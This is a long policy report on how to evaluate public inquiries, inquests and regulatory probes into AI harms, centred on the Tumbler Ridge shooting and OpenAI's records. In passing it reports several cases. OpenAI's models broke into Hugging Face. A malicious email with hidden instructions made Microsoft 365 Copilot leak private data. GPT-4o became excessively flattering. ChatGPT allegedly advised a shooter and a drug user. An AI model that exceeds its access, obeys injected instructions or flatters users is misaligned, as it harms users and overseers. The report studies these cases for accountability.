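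Terms of reference could therefore focus on OpenAI and spare the province, or focus on the previous government's health policy and spare the company. An evaluator should check that they cover the company, the police, gun control and mental health care, and should be suspicious if one is missing. The inquest raises a similar but milder concern, because the Coroners Service belongs to the provincial ministry responsible for public safety. An evaluator should look at who controls the budget and whether any topic was dropped between the announcement and the hearings, without assuming that the coroner is biased.

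A provincial inquiry would also be limited because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who are investigating the shooting, are a federal force, and gun law is mostly federal. After a mass shooting in Nova Scotia in 2020, the federal and provincial governments dealt with this problem by creating a joint inquiry. They had first announced a weaker review but changed their minds within days, after bereaved families protested. Those families influenced the inquiry's form before it began, which is what Fernández Torné's second criterion for truth commissions covers.

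The wording of an inquiry's terms of reference can affect what its chair may do after the final report. The UK's Infected Blood Inquiry examined how the health service came to give patients contaminated blood products. Its terms covered the "nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response, which its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, interpreted as allowing him to keep the inquiry open after the final report to monitor what ministers did. McKee and colleagues point out that chairs without such a phrase in their terms cannot do the same.

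Ministers also have wide discretion over whether to hold an inquiry. In *Public inquiries*, a paper commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, Williams (2026), a law professor at the University of Warwick, finds no pattern in how British governments have used this discretion. For example, there is an inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing, but the government refused to hold a similar one into the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. Courts are generally reluctant to interfere, though Williams credits a group lawsuit against the Post Office with eventually forcing the government to open the Horizon inquiry. People harmed by an automated system may therefore need to win in court before anyone investigates properly. An evaluator who looks only at the inquiries that took place will miss the refusals, which may reveal more about a government's willingness to be examined.

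Most British inquiries have a single chair, usually a serving or retired senior judge. A judge brings independence and experience of weighing evidence, but is unlikely to know how a developer tests a model or decides when to call the police. Technical advisers can provide this knowledge if they join early enough to influence which records the inquiry requests. It may be difficult to find people who know the field but have never worked for, taken money from or competed with a major AI company. McKee and colleagues say ministers have struggled to find chairs for some inquiries even without this complication.

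Legal powers are also less useful when the company is abroad. In March, Sharma could say only that she hoped OpenAI would take part in the inquest and share what it knew, according to Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents for not reporting mass shooter* (2026). A summons from a Canadian coroner or public inquiry may have no direct force in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so replacing the inquest with a public inquiry might not solve this problem.

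### When the company pays

A company that commissions its own review makes all five decisions itself. The best-known example in AI is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

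Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's response, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and collected more than 200,000 documents. In their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Staff had played officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems may have stopped some officials from seeing that part. But the lawyers concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to mislead regulators.

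Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The two investigations differed over intent, which carries the greatest legal danger for a company and is where a firm it has hired will be under the most pressure to be cautious. This doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel was careless or dishonest, since its report had described the omissions in detail.

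The Cruise review was probably better than most of its kind. The company had lost its permits and badly needed to regain regulators' trust, which gave it a reason to cooperate fully and publish a critical report. A company under less pressure could choose a narrower scope or keep the report private. An evaluator should find out whether the company promised to publish before it knew the findings, and whether it could edit the findings.

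The same questions apply to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says a lack of transparency still hides the true extent of the company's violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports both statements, which come from opposing sides in a lawsuit and don't settle the matter. Whether the reports are independent depends on who chose the reviewers, who paid them and what they could see.

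### Cost and delay

British public inquiries cost an average of £8.2 million from 2005 to 2014 and £69.4 million over the following ten years, according to McKee and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because a few very large inquiries can raise an average considerably and inquiries record their costs inconsistently. Legal staff are the largest item, at around a third of spending. The Covid-19 Inquiry itself has cost £192 million, and the UK government has spent another £100 million responding to it.

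An AI inquiry may have good reason to pay for specialists and computing time, so a high cost does not imply poor quality. A cheap inquiry wastes money if it blames the wrong cause. Cost threatens independence when the funder can use it as a reason to end the inquiry. An evaluator should look for a budget agreed at the start and a record of what happened when investigators asked for more money.

Delay is the more serious problem for AI harms. The inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales took over seven years to report. The undercover policing inquiry began in July 2015 but did not hold its first public hearing until November 2020, after long arguments with London's Metropolitan Police over disclosure. During the seven years of the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London, the UK had five prime ministers, and the department responsible for the inquiry had seven secretaries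 of state. So the politicians who receive a report may feel little attachment to an inquiry they did not order.

Inquests can be slow as well. The nine-day inquest in British Columbia took place 21 months after the boy's death. Another, into the death of Jared Lowndes, whom police shot in July 2021, begins on 7 December 2026, according to BC Gov News' *Coroner's inquest scheduled into death of Jared Lowndes* (2026). Global News' *Coroner's inquest to be held into 2021 death* explains that prosecutors decided only in April 2024 not to charge the officers. If the Tumbler Ridge inquest took as long to start as these two, it would open between November 2027 and July 2031. Two cases are too few for a forecast, but they show how long the wait can be when no date has been set.

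OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the models that Van Rootselaar used by then. It has also changed the practice most obviously in question, and says that under its new rules it would have told the police about her. A recommendation in 2028 to report cases like hers would come too late to be of much use, except as a check on whether OpenAI had kept its word. Other findings would stay useful for longer, such as who at OpenAI saw the conversations, what counted as an imminent threat and who decided against calling the police. These concern the organisation, so they would be relevant to its later models and to other companies. Delay does the most damage to technical findings, because investigators may need the exact version of the model to find out how it would have responded. On the day it is set up, an inquiry should therefore ask the developer to preserve that version and the logs.

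Waiting also leaves others to look for answers first. Nine months after the shooting, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), published in the Canadian magazine The Tyee, described the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT, which the inquest has yet to examine. By September, families and survivors had filed 37 court claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Groups push for 'maximum transparency' on Tumbler Ridge gun details*. That month the head of the national police declined to release details of the guns while the investigation continued, and could not say when it would end. The gun control group PolySeSouvient replied that an inquest "should not mean waiting even longer" for facts that the police could safely release, as Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* reports. The group's position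 seems reasonable. Some evidence has to wait for a trial, but investigators should say which evidence and why.

Interim reports are the usual remedy for slow inquiries. After the Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board disclosed in a preliminary report that May that the car's software had detected the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that Uber had disabled such braking while the computer was driving. Other developers could then check their own cars for similar arrangements about eighteen months before the final report. The Infected Blood Inquiry used an interim report in 2022 to recommend early payments to victims, which the government began making that year.

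These examples worked because the early reports were narrow. The first stated facts that investigators could read from the car's records, and the second dealt with people whose need was already clear. Interim findings about blame are riskier because they can prejudice a trial, and people facing criticism should have a chance to respond first, which takes time. An early theory about the cause can also be hard to give up. For an AI harm, a sensible interim report might come within a few months and cover what the system did, whether it is still in use and any urgent precautions, leaving responsibility to the final report. Such a report would do little to help an inquest that has not yet opened.

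### One-off inquiries and standing bodies

A standing body already has the chair, staff and premises that a new inquiry must find before it can look at any evidence. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, within weeks of the event, and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The inquest into the Tumbler Ridge shooting had not opened after a similar period.

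The comparison makes the attorney general look somewhat better than it should, because his office had the easier task of making a plausible case against one defendant, while an inquiry must give an account that is fair to everyone involved. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", but that is an allegation for a court to test. If the parties settle, the public may never get a full account. So although standing bodies in general have the advantage of speed, a prosecutor or regulator is a poor substitute for a body whose job is to explain what happened.

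The United States had something closer to this for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022. The board brought together officials and private experts to review major incidents, and its supporters compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. It completed three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The last, in 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board criticized one of the government's main suppliers this bluntly even though it depended on voluntary cooperation.

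The board also had weaknesses that any AI equivalent would need to avoid. It could not compel evidence. Several members worked for technology companies and had to step aside from reviews that affected their employers or competitors. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation against US agencies, but it reviewed Log4j first and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Its greatest weakness was that Congress had not created it by statute, so the new administration could dismiss its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. This left unfinished their review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board is harder to stop because it has a statute, fixed terms for its members and the power to issue subpoenas.

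The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Such an agency could keep technical staff, build experience across cases and notice when different companies make the same mistake. It would suit events such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the main question is how a system behaved and why its safeguards failed. It would be less suitable as the only inquiry into Tumbler Ridge, because it would probably focus most on the AI, and the chatbot is one possible factor alongside guns, policing and mental health care. In such cases, the agency could do the technical part of a wider inquiry, if the law let it share its findings.

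Williams proposes a different kind of permanent institution for the UK, a Council of Inquiries that would advise Parliament. Parliament could order an inquiry when certain criteria were met and the government had failed to act. The council would also monitor whether the government carried out inquiries' recommendations. Separate inquiries would still investigate, so the proposal addresses who may order an inquiry more than how fast one can begin.

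Two of the proposed criteria would be difficult to apply to AI harms. One requires that a government or public body has failed. Failing to prevent harm by a company could count, but if no public body had a duty to supervise the product, people could argue for months about whether the government had failed. The other requires that people have exhausted other methods of justice. That makes sense for an old scandal whose documents will still exist next year. For harm from a chatbot, it could mean waiting years for lawsuits to finish while the developer replaced the model several times. A council that dealt with AI would need an exception for cases where evidence might disappear or the system was still in use.

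## Access to records, models and witnesses

An inquiry that starts promptly can still fail if investigators request the wrong records or don't get the ones they need. Investigators can examine the ruins after a fire, but most of the evidence about an AI system is on a company's computers, where routine deletion may destroy it before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators should look for. Its framework is designed for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a bank account, but much of it also applies to chatbots. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from a pilot's mistake back to the supervision and company practices behind it.

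### Causes of an incident and the evidence for them

The framework sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent. They include training data, the feedback used in training, the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every request) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that passes information to the model and carries out its decisions). Even a single line in a system prompt can affect a model's behavior. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations.

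Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent did. It may have missed information, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" without assuming that agents think as people do. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors usually lead to them.

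An invented case shows how the groups relate to each other. A pharmacy lets an AI agent read patients' emails and manage their repeat prescriptions. A patient sends a long email asking the pharmacy to cancel her tablets. In the last paragraph she explains that she means only her painkillers and still needs her blood thinner. The agent cancels both, and three weeks later she has a stroke.

The agent appears to have overlooked the last paragraph, but the scaffolding may have cut long emails short, so the paragraph never reached the model. Checking each possible cause in the table requires different evidence, and several organisations may hold it.

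| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would test it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software cut off the end of the email | System | The original email and a log of the text that reached the model | The pharmacy; the company that built the agent |
| A recent update made the model less likely to ask questions | System | A log of changes, the training feedback, tests of the old and new versions | The model's developer |
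| The agent could cancel any medicine without a pharmacist's approval | Context | Permissions and order history in the ordering software | The pharmacy and its software supplier |
| The model took "my tablets" to mean all her medicines | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning and its reply | The developer or the company that built the agent |
| The agent did not check whether stopping a blood thinner was safe | Cognitive | The written reasoning and a log of every action | The developer or the company that built the agent |

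Several of these causes could apply at once, and their remedies differ. If the inquiry had only the agent's final message, it might recommend a better model when the pharmacy needed to go back to requiring a pharmacist's approval.

Ezell and colleagues also divide the evidence into three groups. Activity logs record all inputs to and outputs from the model and the software around it. System documentation and access cover how the developer built and changed the system, and the opportunity to run it. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, the tool's state and any errors it produced. Under the framework, every incident report would include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic tool details. Developers would keep the complete logs and more sensitive documents for investigators who request them, and an inquiry into a death will nearly always need to do so.

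Without these records, outsiders can often say what happened but not why. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might help, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Even full access may not reveal the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it.

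The framework barely covers decisions by a company's staff, and these may matter most after an event like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police about the shooter's account and that executives decided only to ban it. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part. In the South Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, 정 and 정 (2026) argue that companies should keep the reasons for such decisions, and the chain of approval, in a form that nobody can alter. An inquiry should ask for these records as early as it asks for the chat logs.

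### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Investigators may want to put the same question to the model again. One obstacle is that language models choose their words partly at random. At each step the model gives every candidate word or word fragment *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and in the usual method the software picks it with probability

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

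where *T* is a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the highest-scoring candidate nearly always wins, and at a higher one the replies vary more. A number called the random seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Reusing it can reproduce a reply, but only with the same model, software and inputs, and small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can still change the result.

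Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain question 2% of the time. Investigators who rerun the question ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing that reply at least once. With a hundred reruns the chance is 87%, and reaching 95% takes 149. A company's statement that it "could not reproduce" a reply therefore means little unless the company also says how many times it tried. A successful rerun shows that the model can give the reply, but investigators need the log to establish that it did so during the incident.

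The exact model may also no longer be available. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT about drugs, and his family is suing OpenAI. His mother has reviewed more than 700 of his chat logs, but OpenAI says the model involved is no longer available, according to Asianet Newsable's *'ChatGPT Said It Was Safe'*. Regulators have the same difficulty. Canadian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT in 2023 and reported in May 2026. They assessed only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when the investigation began, according to the findings published by British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC).

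Missing conversation history can also mislead investigators, because a chatbot's reply depends on the earlier messages. Nelson's mother testified that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and later began to answer. No court has confirmed her account. If it is right, an investigator who typed one of his later questions into a new chat might get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the safeguards had worked.

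The preservation request that an inquiry sends on its first day should therefore cover:

- the exact model version, with its temperature and random seed;
- the system prompt, scaffolding and safety filters as they were on the day;
- the whole conversation, with uploaded files, stored memories and any web pages the system retrieved;
- the permissions, state and error records of each tool;
- staff messages and review notes about the user or the incident.

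Some records of conversations may not survive for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so by then those conversations would have been gone under a 30-day limit but still available under a two-year limit for flagged accounts. The evidence most at risk concerns users whom nobody flagged, and an inquiry may particularly want to know why nobody flagged them.

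### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been trying since February 2026 to get records about the Tumbler Ridge shooting from OpenAI. The company had an early chance to volunteer them the day after the shooting, when it had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials. The province says OpenAI did not mention its earlier concerns about the shooter at the meeting and asked for a police contact the next day, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Ten days after the meeting, the public learned from *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account.

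The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) gives the commissioner's account of what followed:

1. In February the office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about its applications' "specific interactions" with the shooter. The company did not comply.
2. In June the office opened an investigation. It is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether that was appropriate, including whether replies could influence behaviour.
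3. In September it ordered OpenAI to produce the information.
4. OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order. The office announced this on 27 October, and the news agency reported it on 30 October. OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

OIPC's *Newsroom* listed nothing further about the dispute in November. Nearly ten months after the first request, there is no public sign that the commissioner has the documents.

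OpenAI is entitled to challenge an order it considers too broad or unlawful, and it may have good reasons. But a recent case will make it harder to argue that the commissioner has no authority over an American company. In February 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a 2021 order against Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, because its online activities had a "real and substantial connection" to the province (Hung, 2026, *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)*). A challenge could still cause a long delay, since Clearview's lasted more than four years. That case concerned final findings and remedies, so a dispute over documents could end sooner.

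By contrast, Canada's federal privacy commissioner said OpenAI was open and responsive in the joint investigation that began in 2023, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. That investigation dealt mainly with training data and consent. The records now in dispute could affect lawsuits over eight deaths, which gives the company much more reason to resist, though it has not given this as its reason.

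Those lawsuits have so far made more of the evidence public than the commissioner has. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a US federal judge in California, ordered the public release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, who include the province, had proposed some of the redactions. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also given police the shooter's second account, and that a journalist had reviewed material from her chat history before the ruling. The release should help the commissioner and the coming inquest, but chat logs will not show what OpenAI's policies were or how its staff applied them.

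### Questioning OpenAI at the Southport Inquiry

The UK's Southport Inquiry had the chance to question an OpenAI executive in public. It is a statutory inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024, chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge. Its second phase began on 8 July 2026 and covers people fixated on violence, including how the internet influences and enables them (Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026)). By then the inquiry had sent 69 requests for witness statements to technology companies and others (Sky News' *Southport inquiry chair says young people must be diverted from impulses* (2026)).

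In November Richard Boyle, one of the inquiry's barristers, questioned Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, about a list of more than 30 attacks in which the attackers had allegedly used AI. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Fishman called the number unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. Fishman said that in the Tumbler Ridge case the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for going to the police. He added that experts in the legal team make these judgments and that the process had since improved. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting to January, so the details are worth checking against the inquiry's transcript.

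The answer on Tumbler Ridge closely matches what OpenAI had written to a Canadian minister in February, so the inquiry seems to have obtained a public answer from a senior employee but little new information about the decision. It could have asked who read the conversations, what they recommended and what the written threshold was, and checked the replies against the documents.

OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company's post gave no breakdown, although HeadTopics describes all the referrals as concerning credible and imminent attack plans. Without knowing how many accounts staff considered but did not refer, an inquiry could not tell whether the total reflects a cautious policy or a lax one. It could ask for that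 number and examine an anonymised sample of both referred and unreferred accounts.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the company. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism told the inquiry that ChatGPT had refused 48% of its test requests for information about attacks, compared with 80% for other models. Such tests are valuable, but they measure a product on the day of the test, so an inquiry can't use them to find out what an earlier version told a particular person.

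The choice of witness also limits what an inquiry can learn. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube sent its head of UK public policy, who, when asked about certain violent videos, said he had not reviewed them himself. A policy executive can explain the rules but may know little about how staff applied them in a particular case. Inquiries should ask for the people who made the decision and an engineer who can explain the system, and should record whether the company sent someone else.

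Legal powers did not guarantee cooperation either. In the first phase of the Southport inquiry, which concerned social media and not AI, X refused to provide posts from the attacker's account. According to Yan (2026), in *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*, the inquiry's report said that X had been less willing to cooperate than almost every other organisation. Ireton found that British inquiries can often obtain evidence just by having the power to compel it. That wasn't enough here, perhaps because X was not very concerned about the criticism.

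Regulators may obtain more evidence, but usually in private. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states had already subpoenaed OpenAI by June. The public knows about these subpoenas but cannot see what the companies handed over.

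### Evidence access and results in court

People who challenge an automated decision in court seem to do far better when they can get evidence about the system. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about jobs, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. He counted access as full if the claimants obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and as partial if they had outputs or could infer a pattern. Success meant a judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

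| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 finished cases with at least some access, 101 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without any. All six failures with full access involved Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Those claimants lost even though they could show how the algorithms worked. An inquiry could still have reported what the algorithms did.

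The gap is very large, but Stewart himself says it almost certainly reflects which cases reach the sample. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Claimants may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and defendants may settle when the evidence looks bad for them. Experienced lawyers choose stronger cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in those cases. The strength of a case could therefore explain both the access and the win.

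The study's design adds to the problem. It drew partly on regulators' published settlements and findings, and in most of these the regulator already had evidence and succeeded. In borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to measuring the strength of the case. He also did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same judgment on access in 47, but another person might still have judged them differently. His tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases without access, though the difference hardly affects the result. An inquiry can't use the study to estimate how much more it would achieve with better access.

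In the study, about 93% of claimants with access to evidence succeeded, whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, partly or not at all. Four claimants without access received detailed explanations, and all four lost. Four cases prove little, but the reason is easy to see. The organisation chooses what goes into its explanation, and the claimant cannot check it. The same is true of an executive's testimony or a company's written account of an incident.

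Stewart proposes that people affected by a decision should be able to change the inputs and see whether the result changes. An inquiry could do this with a chatbot, for instance by rerunning a conversation many times with a different stated age. It would need the version of the chatbot that gave the original replies. If the company lost that version after being asked to preserve it, the inquiry could follow a court rule that Stewart cites and infer that the missing evidence would probably have been unfavourable to the company. This inference would be unfair if the company had routinely deleted the version before anyone asked for it to be preserved.

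### Privacy, trade secrets and legal privilege

Companies give several reasons for withholding evidence, some better than others. Privacy is a serious concern, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and logs can also contain information about relatives and friends. But privacy usually justifies limiting who sees a record, not keeping it from investigators altogether. Investigators can read the logs in private and publish a redacted version.

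A California judge largely rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments, CityNews reports. The company cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a US law on the disclosure of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. The redactions she allowed included advice about weapons, which is a safety concern more than a privacy one. She refused to redact sexual content because ChatGPT's replies to someone who called herself a minor were central to the lawsuits. The ruling relied partly on the American tradition of open court records, so it does not settle what OpenAI must provide to the commissioner.

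Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding model weights, training data and code, which competitors could copy. Investigators can often get what they need without taking copies, for example by testing the model on the developer's premises or through a special connection, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. Trade secrecy is a much weaker argument for withholding a conversation the user has already seen, or the rules on when to call the police.

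Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Without it, companies might avoid asking whether they had broken the law. Privilege doesn't normally protect the underlying facts, or an ordinary business record that someone later sends to a lawyer. It may be hard to tell which of an AI company's records are privileged. If OpenAI's legal team decides which users to report to the police, as Fishman reportedly said, the company could claim privilege over some records of those decisions. There is no report that it has done so. An inquiry that faces such a claim should ask for a list of the withheld documents, with dates, authors and reasons, and have an independent lawyer or judge review the disputed ones.

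### A grid for rating access

An evaluator can rate each important piece of evidence by whether the inquiry requested it, obtained it, had it independently checked and published it. If evidence is missing, knowing whether the inquiry requested it helps show whether the inquiry or the company was at fault. An independent check means comparing the company's version with another source, such as the raw logs or a family's copy of the conversation. The inquiry need not always publish everything, but its report should explain what is missing.

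The grid below covers the Tumbler Ridge evidence as of 5 December 2026. No single inquiry has gathered it, so the entries show who did what. The last row, on X, comes from the Southport Inquiry and does not involve AI.

| Evidence | Requested | Obtained | Independently checked | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shooter's ChatGPT conversations | Yes, by the commissioner | Police have the second account and the plaintiffs have logs; no sign that the commissioner has them | A journalist reviewed some; no inquiry has reported a check | Partly, through the press; a court has ordered wider release |
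| The model version that replied | No public record of a request | Unknown | No public record | No |
| OpenAI's policies and practices | Yes, by the commissioner | No sign of it; OpenAI is challenging the order | No public record | In outline, by OpenAI |
| Staff records of the decision not to call police | Yes, by the plaintiffs | Unknown | No public record | No; only OpenAI's summary of its reasons |
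| Figures for referrals to police | Unknown; OpenAI published a total | A total only | No public record | Yes, without a breakdown |
| Posts from the Southport attacker's X account | Yes, by the Southport Inquiry | No; X refused | No | No |

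## Public engagement: the people harmed and the wider public

Company records can show what a system did, but the people it harms often notice a fault long before the organisation admits it. Postmasters, who run British Post Office branches under contract, began complaining about false figures almost as soon as the Horizon accounting software arrived in 1999. A court accepted their account twenty years later. Horizon was not AI, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is the main modern example here because it tried hard to involve the thousands of people the software had harmed.

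People can take part in an inquiry by shaping its mandate, by giving evidence and questioning others, and by learning the results. An inquiry may support one of these well and another badly, so an evaluator should rate each separately. Attendance and the number of submissions are weak measures of all three, because they don't show who stayed away or whether taking part changed anything, such as by leading to a new hearing.

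| Kind of engagement | Better indicators than attendance | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the mandate | Whom the inquiry consulted and whom it missed; which requests changed its scope, powers or membership; whether it gave reasons for refusing others | Successive drafts, consultation responses, the chair's rulings |
| Giving evidence and questioning others | How witnesses compare with everyone affected; whether they had paid lawyers, emotional support and a way to put questions; which findings rest on their evidence | Witness lists, funding decisions, transcripts, the report's footnotes |
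| Learning the results | Whether participants saw the report before the press did; whether they could understand and use it; whether anyone told them what happened to the recommendations | Formats and languages, distribution records, interviews with participants |

To find out which groups were underrepresented, an evaluator can divide each group's share of the witnesses by its share of everyone affected. Suppose 30% of the people wrongly refused a benefit speak little English, but only 6% of the witnesses do. The ratio is 0.2, so the inquiry heard from a fifth as many of them as it would have if representation had been proportional. The calculation needs a reliable count of everyone affected, which perhaps only the agency can supply.

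### Shaping the mandate

Before Timor-Leste had a truth commission, a steering committee held meetings in every district to ask what people wanted from one. Many wanted a record of the killings, but also help living alongside neighbours who had looted or burned houses during the violence of 1999. The commission's mandate grew to include local hearings where people could admit to lesser offences and agree on how to make amends. An evaluator can test a consultation like this by comparing what people asked for with the final legal text.

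The British government set up the Horizon inquiry in September 2020 without the power to compel witnesses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* describes the outrage and accusations of a whitewash that followed, and how pressure from postmasters and their supporters led the government to give the inquiry statutory powers in 2021.

The inquiry then consulted on a provisional list of issues and published a table summarising the submissions, with the chair's decision on each. In May 2022 it announced a hearing on compensation after two law firms wrote on behalf of former postmasters, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Reports and statements*. It later held more hearings on compensation and covered the subject in an interim report in 2023 and in a large part of the first volume of its final report. The letters therefore visibly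 affected how the inquiry spent its time.

The people with this influence were not typical of everyone affected. About 555 claimants had taken the Post Office to court, and many had campaigned together for years, but by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. People with lawyers and an organisation are usually heard first, so an evaluator should check whether anyone spoke for the rest.

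An inquiry may also have good reasons to refuse a request. Ireton (2023) describes two failed lawsuits over the membership of British inquiries. In the Grenfell Tower fire case, the court held that the wishes of survivors and bereaved families could not settle who should investigate. The undercover policing inquiry had about 200 core participants (people or organisations with a formal role), and the court said ministers should treat the views of any one group with caution. The Grenfell chair also refused to appoint a survivor or resident as an expert adviser, because others involved might then see him as biased.

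Political pressure can change a decision even when a lawsuit fails to. After a large public petition, the prime minister agreed to add panel members for the second phase of the Grenfell inquiry. An evaluator should therefore not count every refusal as a failure, but should consider the reasons the inquiry or minister gave and whether the decision later changed.

### Giving evidence and questioning others

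In South Africa, an early draft of the law on the truth commission would have let people apply for amnesty behind closed doors. Human rights organisations objected, and the law that parliament passed in 1995 made public hearings the rule. Victims could attend, oppose an application and have a lawyer question the applicant. They could therefore challenge the account of the person who had harmed them, as well as tell their own stories.

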